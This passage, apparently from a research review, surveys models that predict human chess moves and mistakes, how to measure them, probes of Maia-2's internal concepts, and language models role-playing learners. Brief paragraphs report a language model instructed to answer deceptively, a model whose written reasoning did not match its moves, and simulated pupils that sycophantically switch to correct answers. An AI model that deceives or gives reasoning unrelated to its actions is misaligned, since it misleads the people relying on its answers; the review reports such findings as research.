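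The two studies' results for Leela differ. In the retest, a weak version predicted people's moves slightly better than a strong one, while in the 2020 study the weak versions were much worse. The version numbers may not mean the same thing in both studies.

These were the best results in 2020, but newer models have done better. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report 57.1 percent accuracy for Maia-3 on a set of blitz positions where the original Maia models reach 51.6 percent.

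### Search and recent moves

When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small amount of AlphaZero's tree search to Maia, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more search made no further difference. Search favours moves that work well, which are not always the moves people choose. But *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) slightly improved Maia's accuracy with a search that stays close to its original predictions.

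Including the previous 12 plies raised Maia's accuracy by about 3 percentage points. People follow plans over several moves, so their earlier moves help predict the next one. An engine looking for the best move gains little from this history, because the best move depends almost entirely on the current position. With a newer network, Monroe and colleagues found a smaller gain, from 54.0 to 55.4 percent, when they added the seven previous positions. Most of that gain came from predicting weaker players' moves.

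### What the match rate leaves out

An accuracy of 53 percent may be closer to the limit than it sounds. Suppose players at some level choose between three moves, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Even a model that gives exactly these probabilities would match only half of their moves. The real limit is unknown, but Monroe and colleagues think accuracy levels off at around 50 percent for weak and intermediate players.

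The match rate also depends only on the most probable move. Suppose a second model gives the same three moves probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 percent. It also matches half of the moves, although its probabilities are badly wrong. Perplexity, a measure based on the probability given to the move played, shows the difference:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the move played in position $t$, and $N$ is the number of positions. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely moves. The perfect model in the example has a perplexity of 2.8, and the overconfident one has a perplexity of 4.7.

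The two measures can rank real models differently. For players rated up to 1600, Tang and colleagues found that Maia 1100 matched more moves than Maia 1900, but Maia 1900 had the lower perplexity (4.4, against 5.1 for Maia 1100). They measured perplexity and move matching on different sets of positions, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the model that most often predicts a weak player's move may not give the best estimates of how likely that player's other options are.

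Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, found that Maia's top move matched the move played 51.2 percent of the time on Maia's original test positions, while the move played received an average probability of 38.6 percent. This gap is not necessarily a fault, because the perfect model in the example would average $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2$, or 38 percent. According to *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), the probability that Maia 1900 gives its top move is a good guide to how often that move is played. That check does not cover the less probable moves, which include most blunders.

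When a model's top prediction doesn't match the move a person played, that move is often among its next few choices. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) describes a later network whose top prediction matched the move played 55 percent of the time, and whose five most probable moves included it 91 percent of the time. For players rated below 1100, the figures were 49 and 86 percent.

### Mistakes and differences in skill

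McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured a move's quality by how much it reduced the player's win probability. All the models they tested predicted moves less accurately as this loss grew, but nearly every Maia model predicted blunders better than any version of Leela.

Low accuracy on blunders doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing about them. Even a perfect model's top prediction matches a blunder only when the blunder is the most popular move. If the 20-percent move in the example is a blunder, the perfect model gives it the right probability but never ranks it first. Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders, and attributes this to their rarity in the training data. But a network trained in this way does best by giving a rare move its true frequency, so much of the problem probably comes from taking only the top move as the prediction.

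A model that matches a player's moves fairly often can still be much stronger or weaker than that player. Jacob and colleagues concluded from the results of Maia accounts on Lichess that the weakest model seems to play better than the people it imitates, because choosing the most common move removes many individual mistakes. They estimated that the strongest model plays hundreds of points below its target rating, except in the fastest games.

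Maia models for different rating bands often predict the same move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that models 200 points apart agreed in 77 to 79 percent of positions. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 agreed in 65 percent, even though the Elo formula predicts that a player rated 800 points higher will score an average of 0.99 per game. This fits Anderson and colleagues' finding that the position matters more than the player's rating for a single decision.

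Some of the disagreement between the Maia models is probably noise, because each one learned separately from different games. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rose steadily from the lowest rating band to the highest in only about 1 percent of positions. In one puzzle, Maia 1700 missed a checkmate in one move that Maia 1100 found. A difference between two Maia models in a single position is therefore weak evidence of a difference between players at those ratings.

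### Predicting blunders

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained networks to predict whether a player would blunder on the next move, without predicting the move itself. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, and estimated those chances from the results of Lichess games that reached positions with the same Stockfish score. By the slightly different formula that Lichess publishes, a blunder requires a loss of about 110 centipawns in a level position and about 330 for a player who is 800 ahead. A player more than about 600 centipawns behind cannot blunder by this definition, because their chance of winning is already below 10%.

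The test set had 9 million blunders and 9 million other moves, so guessing would be right half the time. As with the endgame predictions, this balance makes blunders look easier to predict than they are in real games. One version of the task provided only the board, and the other added the players' ratings, the time left and Stockfish's score for the position.

| Method | Board only | With added information |
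|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Simple neural network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Network similar to Maia's | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The comparison with the random forest, the best of the standard methods tried, is not quite fair because the forest was trained on about 3 million moves, while the full training set for the networks had 454 million.

The added information raised the best network's accuracy by 4 points, whereas ratings and time added nothing to the measures of difficulty in Anderson and colleagues' endgames. But the information here also included Stockfish's score, which helps show how large a mistake has to be to count as a blunder. The players' skill and the clock may therefore have contributed little to the gain.

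In principle, a move predictor could estimate the risk of a blunder by adding up the probabilities it gives to the moves that are blunders. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg report that specialised networks predicted blunders far better than Maia did, but they give no figures and do not say how they used Maia.

The Maia researchers also trained networks to predict whether more than 10 percent of the people who reached a position would blunder in it. They used positions that had occurred more than ten times, nearly all from openings and endgames. The best network was right 76.9 percent of the time on a balanced test set of 119,000 positions. The researchers suggest that the task was easier because grouping many people's decisions reduces noise.

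The labels are still quite noisy for positions that few people reached. If 11 people face a position where the true blunder rate is 15 percent, there is about an even chance that at most one of them blunders, and the position is then labeled safe. Some of the network's apparent mistakes may therefore be correct predictions about mislabeled positions.

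## Later move predictors for every rating, the clock and single players

The nine original Maia networks were trained separately, so their predictions for a single position were erratic from one rating to the next, whereas real players improve more steadily. According to Tang and colleagues, the networks might predict a good move at one rating, a terrible mistake at the next and a good move again at the one after that.

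### One network for all ratings

Tang and colleagues replaced the nine networks with a single one, Maia-2, which receives both players' ratings and the board. They sorted ratings into groups, mostly 100 points wide, and the network learns an embedding (a list of numbers) for each group. One part of the network extracts features from the board, and the two players' embeddings change how much weight each feature gets. Because all ratings share the same network, training on games between players rated 1500 also affects its predictions for players rated 1400 or 1600.

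Tang and colleagues used two definitions to test whether this made the predictions more coherent. A position is monotonic if the probability of the correct move rises at every step from the lowest rating to the highest. It is transitional if the model predicts a wrong move up to some rating and the correct move at every rating above it. The table shows how many positions met each definition at each player level.

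| Share of positions | Up to 1600 | 1600–2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic, original Maia | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Monotonic, Maia-2 | 27.6% | 28.5% | 26.4% |
| Transitional, original Maia | 13.3% | 18.1% | 20.5% |
| Transitional, Maia-2 | 22.6% | 23.4% | 21.7% |

The monotonic test is strict, because a model fails it with even a tiny dip between neighbouring ratings. Even a perfect model would not score 100 percent on either test, because a position that players at every level get right has no transition, and in Anderson and colleagues' skill-anomalous endgames the probability of a correct move should fall as the rating rises. Tang and colleagues therefore chose a design that encourages coherence without enforcing it.

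Maia-2 was also more accurate, averaging 53.3 percent over the three levels, compared with 51.4 percent for the best single Maia network. This matters because coherence alone is weak evidence, since a network could pass the monotonic test by raising the probability of the correct move by the same amount everywhere. A version trained only on the original Maia's data reached 52.7 percent, so most of the gain came from the design. Part of the design's advantage is that it can learn from games between players of unequal strength, which the original networks ignored. Perplexity fell from 4.67 to 4.07, which means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the move played rose from about 21 to 25 percent.

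Changing the player's own rating changed Maia-2's predicted move in up to 22 percent of positions, and changing the opponent's rating changed it in up to 6 percent. The earlier models Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 disagreed in 35 percent of positions. These figures come from different positions, but the drop from 35 to 22 percent suggests that much of the earlier models' disagreement was noise.

### Games as sequences of moves

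Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built Allie, which predicts the next move in a game from the sequence of earlier moves, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. They trained it on 91 million blitz games from 2022.

Allie doesn't sort ratings into groups. It learns one embedding for a weak player rated 500 and one for a strong player rated 3000, and represents a rating of $k$ as a mixture of the two:

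$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}$$

The embedding for a rating of 1500 combines 60 percent of the weak embedding and 40 percent of the strong one. Nearby ratings therefore always get similar embeddings, and when a rating has few games, the network can learn about it from games at slightly lower and higher ratings.

Allie also predicts the result of the game and how long the player will think. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.70, but were usually too short. In Zhang and colleagues' adaptive version, the number of continuations Allie explores on each move is proportional to the predicted thinking time and averages 50. Another version explores 50 continuations on every move.

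Both kinds of search raised move-matching accuracy from 55.7 to 55.9 percent, and the benefit of adaptive search appeared at ratings of 2300 and above. But they had very different effects on playing strength, which Zhang and colleagues measured in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie's estimated rating was 2136 without search, 2318 with constant search and 2528 with adaptive search.

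Without search, Allie may have been weak partly because it picked moves at random, in proportion to the probabilities it gave them, and even rare blunders add up over a game. But a version that always played its most probable move still reached a rating of only 2260 against opponents of the same level.

### Squares as tokens

Networks like Allie process units called tokens. Allie's tokens are moves, so it has to infer where the pieces stand. For Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues used the board's 64 squares as tokens. Each token records which piece is on its square now and which pieces were there in the seven previous positions. The network compares every square with every other, with a learned adjustment for how the squares are related, such as being a rook's move apart. It then scores each move as a pair of squares, where the piece starts and where it lands.

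Like Allie, Maia-3 represents a rating as a mix of a weak and a strong embedding, but it sets the weak one at 0 and the strong one at 5000. A rating of 1500 is therefore 70 percent weak and 30 percent strong. This keeps the inputs for nearby ratings similar, but it doesn't guarantee sensible predictions where training data are scarce. Maia-3's training gave all games above 2600 combined no more weight than a single 100-point band. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) raised the rating input in three fixed positions. In one of them, the probability of the top move fell from 65 to 27 percent by a rating of 3200. Carlson considers the rating input unreliable above 2600.

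The table compares these models on the same positions, using the results that Monroe and colleagues report for Allie's test set. The set contains 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022, excluding each player's first five moves and any moves made with less than 30 seconds left. The results have a margin of error of 0.1 points. Parameters are the numbers in a network that training adjusts.

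| Model | Parameters | Top-move accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original Maia, nearest rating | 92 million in nine networks | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with adaptive search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on rapid games, which could have put it at a disadvantage on Allie's blitz benchmark. But when Siu and Istead ran a blitz version of Maia-2 on that benchmark, it still reached only 52.3 percent, compared with Allie's 56.4 percent. Maia-3's lead over Allie is largest for very strong players, whose moves it predicts up to 5 points more accurately than Allie without search.

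GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, also predicted human moves more accurately than Maia-2. Like Allie, it reads the list of moves so far, whereas Maia-2 receives only the current position. The missing move history can't explain all of Maia-2's deficit, because previous positions account for only 1.4 points of the smallest Maia-3's 3.4-point lead over Maia-2.

### What history and the clock add

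Kumar S found much larger gains in August 2026 with Otter, a network for rapid games. Kumar S ran an ablation study, removing parts of the model to see how much each one contributed. Every version received the board and both players' ratings. One also received the last 20 plies, and the full model received those plus the time control and the clock. Kumar S tested them on 1.1 million positions from February 2025, 100,000 from each of 11 rating bands.

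| Version | Top-move accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Board and ratings | 47.61% | |
| With move history | 52.85% | 5.24 points |
| With history and clock information | 55.23% | 2.38 points |

The gains were similar at every level. History added 5.0 to 5.4 points in each band, and clock information added 2.1 to 2.5 points.

Otter's test uses rapid games instead of blitz, weights every rating band equally and includes openings, so its 55.23 percent does not belong between the smallest Maia-3 and Allie in the earlier table. Otter was right 52.1 percent of the time in the first ten plies. Leaving those plies out, as Allie's test does, would raise its overall accuracy to about 55.8 percent, and leaving out the first 30 would raise it to 57.4 percent. Kumar S also compares Otter with the 53.25 percent that Tang and colleagues published for Maia-2, but did not run Maia-2 on Otter's test positions.

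Kumar S probably overstates the case in concluding that ignoring history is the main weakness of models that use only the current position. Otter's version without history was almost 6 points less accurate than Maia-2's published result, though Maia-2 doesn't use history either. The combined gain from history and the clock was also largest in the first ten plies, at 12.6 points. At that stage, the board usually shows which moves the players have made, though not always their order, so a list of them adds little information. Much of the gain there may have come from giving a poorly performing network the same information in a more convenient form. Monroe and colleagues' 1.4 points is a safer estimate of what history itself adds, at least in blitz.

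Even the smaller gain shows that the current position and the player's rating don't fully determine how likely each move is, including each mistake. A Boltzmann model with one $\beta$ per rating gives the same probabilities regardless of the earlier moves and the time left on the clock. But a player may be following a plan or have only seconds left. The earlier moves may also show that someone is playing above or below their rating. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) sorted games into seven rating groups using only the first 16 plies, without a representation of the board. They were right 31.7 percent of the time, compared with 14.3 percent for random guessing.

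These experiments measured prediction accuracy across all moves and did not isolate mistakes, so Dziwniel and Lu's results on blunders and the clock are more direct evidence about human error.

### The limits of top-move accuracy

No model can match every move, because people's choices vary too much. Tang and colleagues point out that even one person won't always choose the same move twice. Monroe and colleagues divide a predictor's errors into those caused by people's inconsistency and those a better model could avoid. They think weak players' moves are easy to model but inconsistent, while strong players' moves are more consistent but made for reasons that are harder to learn. This would explain why making the network larger improved predictions several times as much for strong play as for weak play.

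The limit on prediction accuracy also depends on the model's inputs. For players rated 1100 to 1199, Otter's accuracy rose from 45.6 to 53.5 percent when history and clock information were added, so some of the apparent randomness in these players' moves is predictable from that information.

Top-move accuracy is a poor test of an error model, because most mistakes are not the most popular move in their position. Suppose 8 percent of players blunder in a certain position and the rest play the same good move. One model gives the blunder a probability of 8 percent, and another gives it 0.5 percent. Both predict the good move and are right 92 percent of the time, although the second model underestimates the blunder's probability by a factor of 16.

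Log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the move played, does distinguish them. Researchers usually report its average with the sign reversed, so that lower is better, and call this the log loss. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. If people choose move $i$ with frequency $q_i$ and the model gives it probability $p_i$, the expected log loss is

$$-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i + \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

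The term $-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$ depends only on how varied people's choices are, so no change to the model can reduce it. The other term is zero when every probability is correct and positive otherwise. In the example, the log loss is 0.28 for the accurate model and 0.43 for the other.

Calibration is a separate requirement. A model is calibrated if the moves it gives a probability of 5 percent are played about 5 percent of the time. Calibration matters for estimating how often mistakes will occur, but it is not enough by itself. Blunders made up about 4.5 percent of the decisions Anderson and colleagues used for their amateur predictions, so a model that predicted a 4.5 percent risk in each of those positions would be calibrated but could not distinguish dangerous positions from safe ones.

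Several papers on these models use "calibrated" to mean something other than having accurate probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' "skill calibration" compares Allie's playing strength with its opponents'. Kumar S calls Otter better calibrated because the move played was more often among its five most probable moves, but this doesn't measure whether the probabilities were right.

Siu and Istead compared two versions of UniMaia, a move predictor that takes written instructions. On Allie's blitz benchmark, the standard version had the higher top-move accuracy (55.5 percent against 54.7), but a version with extra training on clock data gave the moves played a higher average probability (43.8 percent against 42.2). They take the higher average probability as a sign of better calibration, but this measure rewards overconfidence. In the earlier example of three moves with probabilities of 50, 30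 and 20 percent, the perfect model scores 38 percent and the overconfident one scores 47.5.

An average log loss can also hide how well a model predicts mistakes. Carlson's Matilda combines Maia-3 with an engine. Maia-3 proposes its 16 most probable moves, Stockfish scores them, and a small network uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. For people rated above 3000 on Lichess, this raised top-move accuracy from 61.1 to 68.2 percent and lowered perplexity from 3.2 to 2.5. (Carlson first had to remove engine accounts and suspected cheaters, which made up at least 76 percent of the raw data at that level.)

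Among players rated above 2800, Matilda's log loss was 34.5 percent lower than Maia-3's when the person played Stockfish's first choice, but 3.8 percent higher when the person played anything else. Many of those other moves were good, but they include all the mistakes, so Matilda may be the worse model of error even though it is the better predictor overall. A fair test would also report the log loss on mistakes alone.

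### Recognising and imitating one player

Two players with the same rating can make different mistakes. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* tried to capture these differences by fine-tuning Maia, which means continuing its training on one person's games. It produced a separate model for each of 400 Lichess players who had played at least 20,000 games. These models predicted their own players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best original Maia network.

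The gain depended heavily on the amount of data, as the researchers found when they included players with fewer games.

| Games by the player | Nearest original Maia | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Fine-tuning on 1,000 games made the predictions worse, probably because the network memorised details of those games that didn't recur. Early attempts to model grandmasters did not produce similar gains.

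Outside the opening, the paper reports average perplexities of 1.95 for the fine-tuned models and 2.15 for Maia 1900. In the opening, it reports 0.92 for the fine-tuned models, which is impossible because perplexity can't be lower than 1. The figures are probably base-2 log losses. If so, the actual perplexities outside the opening were about 3.9 and 4.4, and fine-tuning reduced the log loss there by about 9 percent.

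The fine-tuned models can also identify an unknown player. The researchers ran all 400 models on the player's games and chose the one that predicted the most moves correctly. This picked the right player 98 percent of the time with 100 games and 86 percent with ten. With ten games but without the first ten plies of each, it was right only 47 percent of the time. Many players are therefore recognisable mainly by their openings.

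Over many moves, a difference of a few percentage points in accuracy is enough to tell two models apart. In 3,000 moves, a model that is 55 percent accurate should match 1,650, and one that is 50 percent accurate should match 1,500. The standard deviation of each total is only about 27.

Mistakes were at least as useful as other moves for identifying players. Using only moves that lowered the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, the researchers identified the right player 98.9 percent of the time. They report that about 35 percent of all moves met this definition. That is surprisingly high compared with the 8 percent rate of serious errors that Künn and colleagues found among club players, so many of these moves may not have been obvious blunders.

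When the researchers tried to identify players from their centipawn losses alone, they succeeded at most 1.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent for random guessing. Players are much easier to identify from which moves they choose than from how much they lose on each move. A model that describes each person by a single reliability parameter, such as $\beta$, leaves out most of what distinguishes one person's errors from another's.

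### Style and strength

Few people have played 5,000 recorded games. Maia4All, a later system from the Maia researchers, needs only about 20. It represents each person by an embedding instead of a whole network. As Monroe and colleagues explain, it uses prototype players to choose a starting point for a new person's embedding. It then has far less to learn from that person's own games.

A player's embedding may mostly encode how strong the player is, which a rating already shows. Carlson designed Matilda to avoid this. It gives the player's rating to Maia-3, which stays fixed, and learns an embedding of 32 numbers for each player. Since the rating accounts for most differences in strength, the embedding should mainly capture style. To check, Carlson tried to predict players' ratings from their embeddings. The embeddings explained only 12 percent of the variation in ratings among players rated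 1000 to 2500, and 16 percent among players above 2500, perhaps because Maia-3's rating input works poorly there.

The style numbers helped most at lower ratings, reducing the log loss by 1.4 percent for players rated 1000 to 1250 but by only 0.3 percent for those rated 2250 to 2500. This fits the idea that weaker players differ more in which moves they consider reasonable. These gains are far smaller than the roughly 9 percent from fine-tuning, but the comparison is loose because Maia-3 is a better starting point than the original Maia, so there is less to gain.

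Matilda needs little data to get this benefit. For players it had never seen, fitting the style numbers to ten moves made its predictions worse, raising the log loss by 0.8 percent. Fitting them to about 60 moves, or two games, left the log loss unchanged, and fitting them to 500 moves lowered it by 0.9 percent.

Carlson also tried starting each new player from the average style of players with similar ratings, an approach modelled on Maia4All's prototypes. This lowered the log loss by 0.8 percent before Matilda had been given any of the player's moves. But the style numbers then explained 48 percent of the variation in ratings, four times as much as before, so they separated style from strength much less well.

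## Whether a simulated weak player lacks knowledge

Maia-2 predicts weaker moves when it is given a lower rating, although nothing else in the network changes. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested two explanations. The first is that a low rating makes the network represent less about the position, so it might not represent an attack on a knight, for example. The second is that the network still represents the attack, but the attack has less influence on the predicted move.

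The difference matters when a simulated novice replaces a real one. If a tutor points out the attacked knight, a simulator of the first kind receives new information, while one of the second kind may correct itself far more easily than a real beginner would.

### Positions where the rating decides the move

Jiao and colleagues ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at each of its 11 rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, always giving both players the same rating. They kept the transitional positions, where the predicted move changes from a wrong move to Stockfish's best move as the rating rises, and stays the best move at every higher setting. They also required the move predicted at the lowest setting to be a blunder, which they defined as a move that lowers the player's winning chances by more than 10 percentage points. About 1.15 million positions met both conditions.

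This selection isolates the effect of rating, because nothing else differs between the blunder and the best move. It also guarantees part of the result. In every selected position, the model is wrong at the lowest rating and right at the highest, so it must have the knowledge it needs at some setting. Positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every rating might show that it lacks the knowledge, but the study leaves them out.

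### Reading 172 concepts from the network

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from a network's internal numbers. After each of its two main processing blocks, Maia-2 describes the position with a list of 1,024 numbers, $\mathbf{z}$. The probe gives each number a weight and answers yes if

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b > 0$$

Training adjusts only the probe's own values, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$, and leaves the network alone.

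Jiao and colleagues trained probes for 172 chess concepts, separately at every rating setting. Of these, 128 concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, pins and danger to the king. A program can work out each one from the current board without searching ahead. The concepts are relevant to the blunders because, in 93.6 percent of the selected positions, the low-rated prediction failed to deal with at least one concept that the high-rated prediction dealt with.

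The probes were right about 96 percent of the time at every setting, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across settings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest setting were still right about 93 percent of the time at the lowest, so the network represents the concepts in much the same way at every setting. Jiao and colleagues concluded that a loss of these concepts does not explain the weak moves.

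Maia-2's design makes this less surprising. The rating affects only the later blocks, which add to the board features instead of replacing them. Information about an attacked knight should therefore survive unless a later block cancels it.

Some information does vary with the rating. When Tang and colleagues introduced Maia-2, they probed it for Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position and found that evaluation easier to read at higher ratings. Whether the player could capture the enemy queen was about equally easy to read at every rating. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* also reports that many concepts are easier to read in networks that imitate stronger players. A network trained only on weak players' games might never learn some features, but Jiao and colleagues used a single network and changed only its input.

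The first explanation therefore fails for simple facts about attacked and defended pieces, but it may be partly right for judgements about which side has the better position. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the 172 concepts also leave out plans and sequences of moves.

### Recovering the best move

Jiao and colleagues then tested whether they could get strong moves from the network while it was set to a low rating. They first retrained only the output layer, which turns the final 1,024 numbers into a score for each move. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions. The training examples came from all the rating settings, and the target was always the best move, which Maia-2 already finds at its highest setting. They tested the new layers on positions held back from training.

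Their second method left the network's weights unchanged. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal numbers as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each concept, they found the features most associated with it and strengthened up to 20 of them by a factor of 2 to 20. As a control, they did the same with random features.

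| Measure | Original | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move, below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| Best move, 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| Best move, 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| Best move, 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| Best move, 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
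| Blunder rate | 52.5% | 47.3% | 32.1% | 8.0% |
| Average centipawn loss | 225 | 207 | 161 | 62 |

The last two rows cover only the settings at which the original model missed the best move. The lowest band combines two settings. The model never finds the best move at the lower one and finds it about 29 percent of the time at the other, which gives the band's average of 14.4 percent. At the lower setting, any disturbance to the network could only raise the accuracy, so the random control is important. It accounts for about 2 of the 28 points gained by amplifying the relevant features.

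To check whether the retrained layers had succeeded by memorising how the low-rated states look, Jiao and colleagues trained another set using only the network's states at the highest rating. These layers still found the best move 80.0 percent of the time in the lowest band. The output layer can only reweight the numbers it receives, so the low-rated states must contain most of what is needed to find these moves.

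### How much the interventions prove

However, every position used to train and test a retrained layer had a best move that dealt with that layer's concept. A layer for threats to a piece on f7 could therefore learn that the answer usually involves f7. Choosing that layer for a position is like giving a player the hint "look at f7", and a weak player might solve many more puzzles with such hints. Amplifying the features of a known concept gives similar help.

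Jiao and colleagues also tested each layer on positions selected for other concepts. On average, the layers did worse than the original model in every band except the lowest. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that retraining did not simply produce a stronger player, but the result would probably be the same if each layer had learned a hint. A hint doesn't identify the exact move, so the network's states must still contain much of the information needed to find it. A harder test would train a single output layer on all kinds of positions, including those where the obvious threat is unimportant.

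The probes have a different weakness, which is that they show information is present but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a network can carry information that its later computations never use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this in a language model told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They started with a probe for truth and removed features from the model. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers changed 13 percent of the answers. Removing 16 that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent.

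Information that is hard to read from a network can still affect its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, changing the parts of the network that represent the objects altered the model's answer, even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, the count was easy to read from those parts, but changing them had little effect on the answer.

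Amplifying the features in Maia-2 shows that they can influence the move, but it doesn't show that the original network plays better at high ratings because it gives those features more weight.

The original output layer is also identical at every rating and does not receive the rating as an input. If the predicted move changes, the 1,024 numbers reaching that layer must have changed too, so the network represents something differently at low ratings. One candidate for what changes is the overall evaluation that Tang and colleagues probed. The two explanations are therefore less distinct than they seem. At a low setting, Maia-2 still represents which pieces are in danger, but it may represent less well how much that matters.

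### A novice's moves and a novice's reasons

None of these experiments shows what a real novice knows. Training rewards Maia-2 for predicting people's moves, whatever the reasons behind them. The same network also has to imitate strong players, so it needs to detect threats that many beginners may miss. A beginner who loses a knight may not have noticed the attack, or may have noticed it and misjudged the reply. Maia-2 would get the same training example in either case. Researchers would have to test players directly to distinguish the two, for instance by asking which pieces are under attack.

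A simulator's explanations need a separate test, because they may not match its moves. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* describes a language model trained first to name the best chess move and then improved with reinforcement learning. It played well, but its written reasoning was inconsistent with the moves it chose. A model trained on sequences of several moves instead played about as well, and its reasoning matched its moves.

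Simulated players also need to be tested in unfamiliar situations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* looked for human concepts inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. Recognition of these concepts fell by 10 to 20 percent in games with randomised starting positions, where memorised openings don't help. A simulated novice that is accurate in ordinary games may likewise mispredict how real novices play in unusual ones.

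### Language models that imitate learners

Developers increasingly ask language models to play pupils, so that teachers can practise or tutoring programs can be tested without real children. The closest parallel to the Maia-2 experiments is *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), which had models play historical figures such as Darwin. It used probes to measure how the models represented false claims that the figure would have believed. On its scale, 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Prompts changed what the models said but had little effect on this measure. Even training a large model on 300 answers in character raised the claims' score by only 0.05. A more intensive form of character training raised it by 0.12, and the model then defended the false claims 62 percent of the time when challenged, compared with 14 percent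 after the simpler training. How much an imitation changes the way a model represents such claims therefore depends on how developers produce it.

A model can also describe a character's limits correctly and then ignore them. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested models on scenes in which a character hears someone speak a language the character doesn't know. When asked what was said, characters played by 11 open-weight models mentioned facts from the speech 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. The figure was just as high in scenes where the model had correctly stated that the character could not understand. Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake. Removing the speech from the model's input solves the problem, but developers can't as easily remove the arithmetic that a model learned in training.

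This retained knowledge can spoil a simulated lesson. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested models by giving them a pupil's wrong answer and then one of three kinds of feedback. On one set of arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the correct answer 91 percent of the time when the feedback addressed the pupil's misconception, 89 percent when it addressed a different misconception, and 73 percent when it said only that the answer was wrong. A teacher practising on this simulated pupil would learn little about which explanations work. The test is somewhat harsh, because the prompts did not tell the models what the misconception was, and real pupils sometimes correct a slip once they know it is there. Further training made some models much more selective about which feedback led them to correct the answer.

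Tests that ask isolated questions can miss how often a simulated pupil shows more knowledge than its assigned profile allows. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) collected moments when this had happened and put the teacher's question to several models again. In a subtraction lesson, the model that had played the original pupil broke the profile 62 percent of the time when given only the question and 88 percent when also given the preceding conversation. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose moments where the simulation had already failed. More capable models generally did better, but asking a model to reason for longer did not reliably help.

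Simulated pupils can also be too weak. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that role-played students scored about 50 percent on third-grade mathematics in China, where real pupils averaged 83 percent. On a Brazilian science exam, the role-played students were too strong, answering about 82 percent of the questions correctly where real students averaged 39 percent. Jiang and colleagues then asked the same model to predict what a particular learner would do, which is closer to Maia-2's task. The model summarises the learner's past answers, predicts whether and how the learner will go wrong, and writes an answer to match. This requires the model to use its knowledge of the correct solution instead of suppressing it.

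In one example question, a student walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and walks back at 15. The average speed is 12 metres a minute, and all the role-played students gave that answer. The predictive method forecast that the real learner would average the two speeds and answer 12.5, and the real learner did get the question wrong.

The predictive method's averages were within about two percentage points of the real ones on all three sets of test questions. The method was less successful at predicting individual answers. In the Chinese data, it correctly predicted whether a pupil would get a question right 75 percent of the time, but always predicting a right answer would have been correct 83 percent of the time.

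## Error as limited search instead of random noise

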